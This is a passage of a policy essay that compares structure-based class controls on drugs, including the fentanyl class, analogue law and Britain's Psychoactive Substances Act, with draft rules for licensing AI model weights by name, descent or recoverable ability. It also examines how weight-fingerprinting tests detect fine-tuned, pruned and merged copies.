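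With a list, officials have evidence about every substance on it, and anyone can check whether a substance is listed. But dravine-2 would stay off the list until officials had noticed it, identified it and gathered that evidence.

### Generic definitions

A generic definition describes a family of chemicals by their structure. Britain added its first generic definitions to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 in 1977, and one for fentanyl in 1986. The DEA later based its fentanyl definition on the British one, according to GAO.

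The US definition is now in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act. It covers any substance "structurally related to fentanyl by 1 or more" of five modifications. Two replace a ring of atoms in the fentanyl molecule with another ring, two attach extra groups of atoms from a set list, and one swaps a side group for another of the same type.

Because chemists can combine the modifications, a short definition covers a great many substances. If a molecule had five parts, and a chemist could leave each part alone or change it in any of five ways, the number of variants would be:

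6⁵ − 1 = 7,775

These numbers are illustrative, but the actual class also contains thousands of substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The Attorney General may publish a list of known members, but a substance that fits the definition is in Schedule I even if it is not listed.

A generic definition would cover dravine-2 from the day the chemist made it, if the drafters had included that kind of change. Makers can still look for changes the drafters left out. After Britain defined several families of synthetic cannabinoids (drugs that imitate cannabis) in 2009, makers turned to molecules outside the definition. The government widened it in 2013 and again in 2016.

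### The analogue rule

An analogue rule covers whatever is similar enough to a banned drug, without specifying in advance which changes count. The American version is the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. It treats a substance that someone intends for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if it passes two tests:

- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
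- Its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it is.

The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether a substance must resemble a banned drug in both structure and effect. It lists structure, actual effect, and claimed or intended effect, with an "or" before the last, so a prosecutor could argue that any one of the three is enough. Most courts require a similar structure as well as a similar effect, because otherwise coffee or alcohol could count as an analogue of a banned drug.

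A jury decides whether dravine-2 is an analogue after hearing expert witnesses. No official decides this beforehand, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next. Federal prosecutors told GAO that different juries can reach different conclusions about the same substance. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because experts, including some of the government's own chemists, disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to that of a banned drug. The court held that the Act was too vague to apply to AET. Other courts have mostly upheld the Act.

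In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided what a defendant has to know. Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants to a shop in Virginia as "bath salts", with labels stating that they were not for human consumption. The appeals court had required proof only that he meant people to consume them. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance, which they can do in either of two ways:

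- They can show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was.
- They can show that he knew which substance it was and what made it an analogue, meaning its structure and effect, even if he had never heard of the Act.

The Court added that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness. It protects a courier who thinks a parcel contains soap, but it gives less protection to a chemist who knows the structure and effect of dravine-2 and honestly believes that it differs enough from dravine to fall outside the law. That chemist already has the knowledge that the second route requires.

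### Control by effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 classifies substances by their effect rather than their chemical structure. It covers any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Making, supplying or importing such a substance for people to take is an offence, but possessing it for personal use is not, except in places such as prisons.

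On its own, this definition would ban coffee and beer, so the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, ordinary food and medicines, along with drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Selling Dravine-2 would be illegal if it had an effect, and so would selling a new molecule that worked in the same way.

Prosecutors have to prove the effect, and people can disagree about what counts. In 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", a group of inhaled chemicals, were outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Rochester*, a case about laughing gas, that indirect effects count too. A Home Office review the same year found that the Act had largely ended open sales in shops, though street dealers had taken over some of the trade.

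The table applies each rule to three hypothetical products.

| Rule | Close variant of dravine with the same effect | Close variant with no effect | Unrelated molecule with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual listing | Not covered until officials add it | Not covered | Not covered until officials add it |
| Generic definition | Covered if the change is in the definition | Covered if the change is in the definition | Not covered |
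| Analogue rule | Covered if a jury finds it similar enough | Covered only if the seller claims or intends an effect | Not covered, on most courts' reading |
| Control by effect | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines designs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a ban based on purpose with lists of named chemicals and chemical families. The ban, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

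Purpose matters because a city may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in bombs. The quantity test makes false claims about purpose harder to defend. A laboratory can plausibly say that it needs a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a hundred tonnes.

The Convention's three schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors can check. Some entries name a single chemical, such as the poison ricin, while others describe a family, such as the one that includes the nerve agent sarin. The duties depend on how much ordinary use a chemical has. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few peaceful uses. Phosgene, which factories use to make plastics, is in Schedule 3, and governments must declare a plant only if it makes more than 30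 tonnes a year.

The ban can also cover chemicals that are not on the schedules. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. No schedule listed it, but it was already a chemical weapon under the purpose test. In 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, which brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

Broad wording like this can also cover things nobody had in mind. Congress copied much of the Convention's definition into American criminal law, and federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and overturned her conviction. The Court observed that the law, as the government read it, would have covered ordinary household chemicals.

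### Fentanyl-related substances from 2018 to 2025

On 6 February 2018, the DEA used its emergency power to put a whole class of fentanyl variants into Schedule I. The order covered the same five modifications as the later Act and excluded variants the agency had already listed by name. Until then, American officials and legislators had generally listed specific substances.

The DEA could use its emergency power to ban the class quickly, but the ban would last only two years, with a possible third. To make the ban permanent without Congress, the DEA needed HHS to evaluate the whole class on the usual eight factors. HHS officials doubted that they could do this for thousands of substances, many of which nobody had made, so realistically only Congress could keep the ban in place.

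Congress extended the order on the day it was due to expire in 2020 and asked GAO to study its effects. By June 2025 it had granted ten extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2021), members considered the administration's proposal to make the class permanent, with a faster way to reclassify substances that turned out to be less dangerous. More than 100 civil rights groups had concerns about the class, partly because it would expose more people to mandatory minimum sentences.

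Meanwhile, the DEA kept listing individual members of the class. In December 2024, it proposed permanent controls on the seven variants. The temporary order was due to expire at the end of that month. Listing the variants by name protected their controls in case Congress failed to act.

The HALT Fentanyl Act made the class permanent in July 2025. It also applied certain mandatory minimum sentences and simplified the rules for research, but did not include the faster removal procedure.

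### Whether new variants declined

The DEA tracks drugs through reports from police laboratories. According to GAO, in 2016 and 2017 laboratories made 7,058 reports of fentanyl variants that the law did not yet name. In 2018 and 2019 they made 787, an apparent fall of 89%.

Most of this fall seems to come from a change in what the DEA counted. Shortly before the order, the agency had listed 11 variants by name, so the second figure leaves out their 5,065 reports. Adding them back gives 5,852, a fall of only about 17%. The comparison is rough, but it shows that the headline figure proves little. Over the same period, reports of all fentanyl variants and related compounds, including ingredients, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

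The number of newly discovered variants is better evidence, because listing a variant later does not change the count. The DEA identified 26 new variants from January 2016 to January 2018, about one a month, and 12 from then to the end of July 2020, about two every five months. The later variants also spread much less. One earlier variant, acryl fentanyl, accounted for 2,149 reports in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as many as all 12 later variants combined.

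This fits the DEA's explanation that the order removed the main reason to invent variants. Developing a new molecule takes effort, and there is less point if the result is illegal from the start. The agency calls the order the main cause of the decline but acknowledges that China's controls and the DEA's own listing of individual variants probably helped. Prices, detection methods and police priorities may have mattered too. GAO did not try to separate these causes, partly because it had only two years of data after the order.

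Prosecutors rarely used the order, bringing eight cases under it by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service found that federal courts sentenced three people for trafficking substances in the class in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, compared with 248 for fentanyl variants of all kinds. If the order reduced the supply of new variants, it probably did so by deterring makers. The small number of cases is consistent with deterrence, but also with the order having been unnecessary.

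The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that opposed making the class permanent, argued that the order had not reduced deaths from synthetic opioids or trafficking in the class. But total deaths are a poor test of the order, because it did not change the law on fentanyl itself. GAO cites federal health data showing that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its variants fell. No national count separates deaths caused by the class from other fentanyl deaths, so nobody knows how many lives the order saved, if any.

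### Movement to other drugs

The same health data suggest that traffickers switched from fentanyl variants to ordinary fentanyl, as would be expected once the variants lost their legal advantage. Whether the switch made users safer depends on which variants disappeared, because some are weaker than fentanyl but carfentanil is about 100 times as potent.

Production may also have moved between countries. China, then a main source of fentanyl for the United States, controlled the whole fentanyl family in May 2019. Its definition lists four structural modifications and, according to American officials, is slightly broader than the American one. US border officers seized fentanyl or its variants arriving from China 352 times in the 2018 fiscal year, but only ten times in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Over the same periods, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, more than offsetting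 the fall. The Chinese rule cannot explain all of this shift, because seizures from China had begun falling well before it took effect. The border data also count fentanyl and its variants together.

A third possibility is that makers moved to nitazenes, opioids that the fentanyl definition does not cover because their structure is different. Chemists first made them in the 1950s while looking for a better painkiller than morphine. Some are more than ten times as potent as fentanyl. According to Larkin, they appeared on the illicit market in 2019, the year after the American order and the same year as the Chinese one.

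The timing fits the idea that class controls pushed makers toward nitazenes, but there is little other evidence for it. Larkin gives no data on makers changing products, and medical examiners do not routinely test for nitazenes, so even their spread is hard to measure. Nitazenes also became a serious problem in Britain, which had controlled the fentanyl family since 1986. The American order did not change British law, so China's rule, which applied to suppliers who sold abroad, seems a more plausible trigger there.

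Britain added a generic definition of nitazenes in January 2025, and China put them under class control that July. Governments that define one family at a time can therefore fall behind drug makers, as they do when they list single substances. But finding a new family of potent drugs is harder than changing one atom, so each definition should last longer than the listing of a single substance.

### Harmless members of the class

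The main scientific objection to generic definitions is that similar molecules can have very different effects. In 1985 the DEA temporarily banned two relatives of fentanyl because of their structure, then lifted the ban a year later because it found no evidence that people could abuse them. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, has a structure similar to heroin's. More than 100 organisations argued in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* that people could go to prison over substances with no potential for abuse.

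The DEA replied that scientists understand the link between structure and effect unusually well in opioids. It also drafted the definition to leave out the two inactive substances. By March 2021 HHS had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all of them had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. These 15 are weak evidence about the thousands of substances that nobody has sold, because the DEA had used police laboratories to find the substances it sent for evaluation, and traffickers choose drugs that work.

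GAO's study also counted 31 variants that the DEA had listed by name and that would otherwise have fitted the definition. Five of them (16%), including the surgical painkiller remifentanil, were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. The definition exempts these five because another schedule already names them, but a similar medicine discovered later would start in Schedule I.

Generic definitions also miss dangerous substances with a different structure. The R Street Institute gives a similar example from tobacco law. American rules cover nicotine from any source, but it is unclear whether they cover chemicals that imitate nicotine. The institute argues that regulators should establish each substance's effect before they act. That would avoid banning harmless substances, but it would bring back the delays of individual listing.

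Congress has also combined the two approaches. A 2012 law on synthetic cannabinoids covers substances that both belong to one of five structural families and act on a particular receptor. HHS officials said a similar test for fentanyl variants would reduce the need to remove harmless ones from control later. The DEA objected that nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2019 bill would have gone further and defined a class of opioids by their action on a receptor alone.

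A possible compromise is to keep the structural definition but let defendants avoid conviction by proving that a substance is inactive. Police and chemists would still know in advance what the definition covers, but a poor defendant might struggle to pay for the tests.

### Research and removal

Placing a substance in Schedule I also makes it harder to study. Researchers need approval from their state, their institution and the DEA, and getting all three can take more than a year. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the fentanyl class between 2018 and GAO's report. The median time from a complete application to a decision was 56 days, but one took 216. These figures leave out scientists who never applied, including one who told GAO that his small institution could not manage the registration process.

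The HALT Fentanyl Act makes research easier in several ways:

- Scientists who already have a registration for Schedule I or II drugs can start work on another Schedule I substance 30 days after notifying the government. Those without one must get a response within 45 days. Both rules apply only to certain work, such as research funded by the health, defence or veterans' departments.
- Colleagues at one institution can work under a single registration, and so can several sites in the same city or county.
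- A registered scientist who is already studying a substance when it enters Schedule I can continue, but must apply for permission within 90 days.

These changes deal with much of the paperwork, but they do not make it easier to get a harmless substance out of Schedule I. The DEA can remove a substance only after HHS has evaluated it on all eight factors. Petitions to reclassify drugs take about nine years on average, according to an estimate GAO cites from people who challenged marijuana's classification. Schedule I status also discourages the research that could provide the evidence for removal.

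In 2019, a group of federal agencies proposed a faster procedure in which HHS would consider only four of the eight factors. The DEA would then have to act within 90 days if HHS found no potential for abuse, or within 180 days if it found a low potential. Congress left this procedure out of the HALT Fentanyl Act, although several rival bills included a fast procedure. One of them, the SAFE Act, would also allow courts to reduce a sentence if officials later reclassified the substance involved.

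Academics have proposed a separate list for new substances whose medical value nobody has studied. Recreational use would still be illegal, but officials would treat the substances' medical value as an open question. Larkin notes that Congress would have to change the law to create the list. The idea seems sensible because a class control necessarily covers many substances before anyone has studied them.

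### Fair warning and punishment

Critics of class controls often prefer the analogue rule, despite its vaguer wording. The organisations that signed the Human Rights Watch letter argue that the rule rightly makes prosecutors prove that a new substance is harmful or that the seller meant it to be. They also note that the Justice Department has called its record in such cases very good. Prosecutors reply that each trial needs expert witnesses and that juries reach inconsistent verdicts.

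A generic definition gives chemists much clearer warning. The maker of dravine-2 can compare its structure with the definition before selling any, without guessing what a jury will consider similar. A street seller usually can't do this, because the product may be a mixture whose contents only a laboratory could identify. The police have the same difficulty, and often learn only from laboratory results that a member of the class is present.

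An overly broad definition can do harm because the penalties are severe. According to the Human Rights Watch letter, a trace of a fentanyl variant in a ten-gram mixture can bring a mandatory five-year sentence, even without evidence that the seller knew the mixture contained it. More than half of the federal cases involving fentanyl variants in 2019 were against street-level sellers or others with minor roles, while about a tenth involved the most serious roles. Lower penalties for people who did not know what they were selling would reduce this harm without giving makers a new way around the definition.

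## How a class-based rule for model weights would work

Drug laws can define a family of drugs by chemical structure because a laboratory can identify the structure from any sample, and the structure gives a fair idea of what the drug does. A similar rule for model weights needs a property that a tester can measure from the weights and that gives a fair idea of what the model can do.

Two proposals already borrow from other parts of drug and chemical regulation. Williams and colleagues look at how regulators approve generic medicines and how chemical suppliers vet their customers, to find duties suited to firms that modify AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares a national register of AI models with REACH, the European Union's registration system for chemicals. The draft rules below adapt the class definition instead. They are illustrations, not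 wording from any bill.

### What could stand in for chemical structure

*Architecture.* A model's architecture is how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Anyone who has the files can read it, but it reveals little about what the model can do, since a model whose weights are still random numbers has the same architecture as the finished one. Unrelated models often share an architecture. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, and 141 of the 210 possible pairs had no common ancestor. Architecture is also easy to change. For example, StripedHyena-Nous-7B contains some of Mistral-7B's layers but has a different architecture.

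*Behaviour.* Two models that answer alike may be related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives both models the same prompts, measures how often they produce the same next token, and compares that rate with the agreement between one of them and several unrelated control models. Without controls, the comparison can mislead, because two models that write Python code for French speakers will often agree just because they do the same job. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of Amber, which a different group trained from scratch, than to those of Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2.

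A model's *lineage* is the chain of models from whose weights it descends. Lineage predicts ability fairly well, since a descendant starts with everything its parent learned, and it leaves traces in the weights that others can measure. It is therefore the closest match to chemical structure, which identifies a drug whoever made it. But lineage is a fact about a model's history, so two models with identical abilities may have no common ancestor.

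### How to compare two sets of weights

A developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Pre-training changes these weights a great deal, but fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles its parent model weight by weight.

Zhu and colleagues' test relies on hidden units, the thousands of small parts in each layer that each compute one number. Their order is arbitrary, since shuffling the units along with their connections would leave the model's answers exactly the same. If two models started from different random numbers, unit 7 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 7 in the other than to resemble unit 700. But in a fine-tuned copy, unit 7 still looks like the parent's unit 7.

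A tester therefore shuffles one model's units *T* times and counts the number of shuffled versions, *k*, that are at least as close to the other model as the original is. The result is a p-value:

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

If the models are unrelated, the original order is equivalent to one more shuffle, and *p* will be 0.01 or lower 1% of the time. With 99 shuffles, 0.01 is the lowest value the test can give. A faster version by Zhu and colleagues matches each unit to its closest counterpart and checks whether the matches line up. For related models, it gives values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for their software to store.

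The test found all 69 related pairs among the 21 models. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through successive rounds of fine-tuning on a total of 750 billion tokens. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget, more than the one-third at which European guidelines treat a modified model as new. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2.

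To look for false matches, they trained two models on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. The tests did not identify the two models as related. The lowest of 16 results was 0.027, about what chance would produce. But the models were trained on at most 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal training run.

### Error rates when the regulator has millions of models to check

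Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Comparing each of them with 100 listed models would take 290 million comparisons. A regulator that treated any *p* of 0.01 or less as a match should expect about 2.9 million false matches. If it required 10⁻¹² or less, it should expect about 0.0003. It can set such a strict limit because the related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' tests had *p*-values far below that. The guarantee also depends on the training of only one of the two models, so a regulator that knows how a listed model's developer trained it can rely on a match without trusting anyone else.

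Bin Adil and Aamir built a faster tool, but it has no such guarantee. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, takes about two minutes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. In a benchmark of real models with documented parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 descendants and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are good, but the test was so small that the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag 29,000 repositories for each listed model.

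Some models are similar because they were made with the same recipe, not because they share weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested more than 110 pairs of models, including pairs of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier tests often confused such pairs with unrelated models. The paper's measure, which tracks how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer, mostly puts them between unrelated models and true descendants. This middle group is hard for a law to handle, because a rule on descent should cover a smaller model in the series only if its developer made it from the larger one's weights.

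A 2025 dispute involved a measure of this kind. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the weights spread in each layer of different models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated pairs usually fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The figure is suggestive, but a court should probably want a second kind of evidence before holding a company liable.

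### What defeats the comparison

Shuffling a copy's hidden units takes almost no effort and defeats the simplest tests, so Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust one. In most current language models, each layer has two sets of weights that work in pairs, so anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other the same way or the model stops working. The robust test matches the units of two models twice, once with each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. On 141 pairs of unrelated models, its results were distributed as true p-values would be, though there is no proof that this always holds. The test still identified a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced one layer's main block with a new one trained from scratch, which they tried with each of the 32 layers.

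Heavy fine-tuning seems a poor way to hide a model's origin. In *SELF* (2025), Llama 2 7B remained close to the original on another weight-based measure even after fine-tuning had badly damaged its performance. But Bin Adil and Aamir point to published attacks that defeat fingerprints their designers had thought robust, and they do not claim that their tool can withstand large-scale retraining. Starting with somebody else's weights becomes less useful, however, as the retraining needed to hide their origin increases.

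Some ordinary modifications cause trouble as well:

- Compression is usually harmless to the test. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. With a different compression format, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool declined to give a verdict but still ranked the true parent first.
- Pruning changes a model's dimensions, which rules out the simplest tests. The robust one worked anyway, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.
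- Adding layers can hide a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, though it did report the mismatch in layers.

Mergers are easier to analyse than one might expect. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents, so a sample of the merged weights, *y*, is roughly the same average of samples from the parents:

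*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃, where *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ = 1

Bin Adil and Aamir recovered shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% for a model whose author had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%. The method only works if the tester already has the true parents among the candidates. When they left a model's true parent off the list, the calculation gave one of its grandparents a meaningless share of 44%.

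Two limits are more serious for a law. First, the tests cannot distinguish models descended from a listed model from those that only share an ancestor with it. If the listed model is itself a fine-tuned version of an older one, every other version of the older model will match it without descending from it. Second, weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because a student model has none of its teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher.

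Output tests might help with distillation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) develops exact tests that need no access to the suspect model beyond its outputs. But the tests rely on the order of the original developer's training data, which many developers would not want to disclose. They also require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

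### Four draft rules

Heron, the hypothetical model that solves 62% of a set of official hacking exercises, can serve as an example again. Suppose its developer fine-tuned it from an older, weaker model, and that a regulator has put Heron on a list because of its score. The test budget is $250,000 for computing, data and staff. Each rule is one sentence:

- *By name:* No one may publish the weights of a listed model without a licence.
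- *By descent:* No one may publish without a licence the weights of a listed model, or of any model made from them directly or through other models.
- *By descent and ability:* No one may publish without a licence the weights of any model that descends from a listed model and can solve half of the official exercises after further training within the test budget.
- *By ability:* No one may publish without a licence the weights of any model that can solve half of the official exercises after further training within the test budget.

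They correspond roughly to four ways of controlling drugs: listing them one at a time, the generic definition, the analogue rule and Britain's control by effect. The ability clauses use recoverable capability because relying on a score at release would exempt a model whose skill is only hidden.

The table applies the rules to seven models. The scores are invented, and each represents the best score a team could reach within the test budget.

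| Model | Best score | By name | By descent | By descent and ability | By ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy of Heron | 61% | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Copy fine-tuned for customer support | 62% | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Copy after unlearning (18% at release) | 60% | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Pruned copy | 54% | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
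| Merger of 30% Heron and 70% an unlisted relative | 45% | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Student distilled from Heron | 55% | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Independently trained equal | 62% | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### What descent catches and what it misses

The rule that identifies a model by name fails in almost every case. Even whether it covers the compressed copy is disputable, since every number in that copy's files differs from Heron's. The government letter that restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026 worked because one company held the only copies.

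A rule based on descent works best for the copy after unlearning. An ability test can miss this model if the testers don't find the right way to retrain it, but its weights still match Heron's, so the regulator doesn't need to test its abilities. The same is true of any cheap modification that leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged. The rule also applies regardless of who modifies the model. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do, and a rule based on descent would cover the subsidiary's model too.

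As drafted, the rule would cover even a merged model that is only 1% Heron. Parliament could set a minimum share, say 10%, and testers could often measure it. But the share of Heron's weights in a model is a weak guide to how much of Heron's skill it has, and someone could lower that share by merging the model with another one. A minimum share would also be hard to apply to a model like StripedHyena, which contains a few complete layers from another model and none of its others.

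The rule has gaps for student models and for independently developed models that match Heron's capabilities. A clause covering students would do little against a company that secretly distils a rival's model. An independent model doesn't descend from Heron, so the regulator would have to list it as a new root. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so an unrelated developer could produce Heron's equal within the year.

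Somebody has to decide which models go on the list, and ability is the only sensible reason for putting them there. A rule based on descent therefore saves the regulator from testing every copy, but the regulator still has to test the original.

A rule based on ability alone gives the best results in the table, since it covers every model that reaches 50% and exempts the one that doesn't. But this requires testing every model. Testing the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face would cost $20 billion at $250,000 each, and $480 million even at $6,000 each. Anyone who modified a model would also not know whether they needed a licence until the test was over.

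The combined rule covers nothing that the rule by ability misses. Its advantage is that only descendants of listed models need a test. Most copies are used harmlessly, but the rule would still cover nearly every lightly modified one because its weights can be made to do harmful things. For example, the owner of the customer-support copy may use it only to answer questions about late parcels, yet anyone who downloads it can restore Heron's hacking skill. The same is true of a hospital's lightly modified copy.

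Some descendants are harmful in use. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Without exemptions, a rule based on descent would treat those copies the same as the hospital's.

### Where the chemical comparison holds

In both fields, a family definition covers altered copies that a list of names misses, but it also includes harmless members and leaves out unrelated drugs or models that are just as dangerous. Nitazenes fall outside the fentanyl family, as the independently trained model falls outside Heron's.

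A rule based on a model's descent may give clearer warning than one based on a molecule's structure. A chemist has to compare a new molecule with a technical definition, but a firm that downloads Heron and fine-tunes it knows what it started from. Firms further down the chain may not know. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, according to a survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, and a renamed copy of Heron could pass through several firms before anyone notices. A quick scan before fine-tuning would reduce that risk. The law could also keep its heavier penalties for people who knew they were using a listed model, much as American drug law requires proof that a seller of an analogue knew what it was.

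### Where it fails

If a laboratory finds that one sample of dravine-2 has no effect, the same will be true of every other sample, now and later, because the molecule doesn't change. What a model can do, however, depends on its tools and on further training. Heron's unlearned copy scores 18%, or 60% if the tester retrains it first. A street dealer has no comparable way to turn an inactive fentanyl variant into an active one for a few dollars.

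The other large difference is that model weights can be easily copied. Every gram of a drug takes ingredients, equipment and time to make, so police reduce the supply when they seize a shipment. Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make more, so seizing a copy achieves little, and a limit on quantity like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be pointless.

This also weakens deterrence, which was probably the main benefit of controlling fentanyl variants as a class. A company that wants customers or a good reputation will probably respond to a class rule much as drug makers did, but someone who strips a model's safeguards and posts it anonymously for free has no sales to lose.

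Models can also become more dangerous as they pass from one developer to the next. If a start-up trains an unlisted model until it is more capable than Heron, the result isn't derived from any listed model, so only the rule by ability would cover it. Chemists can also make a stronger drug from a legal starting material, but they have to repeat the work for every batch, while the start-up has to train its model only once.

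### Exemptions for descendants

A descendant model can qualify for an exemption if it lacks the dangerous ability or adds nothing to what people can already get.

The first ground for exemption suits the merger in the table, which stays at 45% even after further training. It would rarely help a hospital, whose copy has all of Heron's recoverable skill. The hospital needs the second ground, which depends on what the regulator decided about Heron. If the regulator granted a licence and Heron's weights are already public, a copy that writes discharge letters should be exempt, because it gives an attacker nothing new and requiring another licence would waste time. If the regulator refused a licence and the hospital has a leaked or private copy, the same modification should not be exempt, because publishing it would release Heron under another name.

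For copies of a public model, the law could ask whether the modifier has made things worse. Williams and colleagues suggest a scheme along these lines. Duties would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier has either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or has other reason to believe that the risk may now be unacceptable. Such reasons could include:

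- a warning from the original developer about that kind of change
- a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields
- a large amount of added compute, which they suggest setting very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold for original developers.

A modifier that meets these conditions would have to register and then show either that its changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has taken measures to reduce that risk. The hospital would have no such obligations. For open weights, the weak point is letting modifiers reduce the risk with new safeguards, since the next user can remove those too. Confining the model to a restricted environment, which Williams and colleagues also mention, would work only if the modifier didn't publish the weights.

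The maker of a generic drug has to show that it is equivalent to the original, and Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks. The comparison works for safeguards, but proof that a copy matches Heron in a dangerous skill would be a reason to control the copy.

### Who has to prove what

The regulator should have to prove descent, because the comparison takes few resources and a false accusation could ruin a small developer. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool could make, so it gives no firm result when it puts the probability of descent between 50% and 90%. The tests also can't tell whether a model descends from the listed one or only shares a parent with it, so the accused developer should be able to rebut a match with training records, or by showing that it published its model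 before the listed one existed.

It is harder to decide who should have to prove that a modified model is safe. Under REACH, companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year have to register it and supply safety data. American drug law in effect leaves a harmless member of the fentanyl class in Schedule I until two government agencies have finished a long review. Neither arrangement suits thousands of small modifiers. It seems fairer to presume that minor changes to a public model are safe unless the regulator shows otherwise, and to require modifiers to prove safety if they have removed safeguards or added a lot of training. Aviation regulators similarly give minor changes to an aircraft little review, require a separate certificate for major ones, and may treat a fundamental redesign as a new aircraft.

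When the modifier does have the burden, the regulator should have a deadline. Without one, an unanswered application would work as a ban.

The original developer can also do some of this work for everyone. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption for modifiers if the developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. Recoverable capability makes it possible to say how far such an exemption should extend. Suppose someone spends *c* on modifying a model that passed its test, and an attacker then spends *b* on the modified copy. The attacker has reached nothing that the two sums together could not have bought from the original:

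*s*(copy, *b*) ≤ *s*(original, *c* + *b*)

Suppose testers spent $1 million on the original model and it stayed below the threshold with a safe margin. If the law requires protection against a $250,000 attack, a modified copy that cost up to $750,000 to make would need no test of its own. Firms that modify the model in turn would share this $750,000 allowance, so they could not evade the limit in small steps. The allowance would not cover a merger with another model, because that brings in skills that somebody else paid for. It would shrink as training gets cheaper.

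This approach passes on good test results as well as restrictions from a model to its modified versions, and it would spare most modifiers from testing under a capability-based rule. It requires records of who changed what. Williams and colleagues point to European food law, which requires a business to be able to name its supplier and its customers, and suggest that modifiers keep records of the original model and their changes to it. For open weights, only tracing a model back to its source is realistic, because a developer doesn't know who downloads its files.

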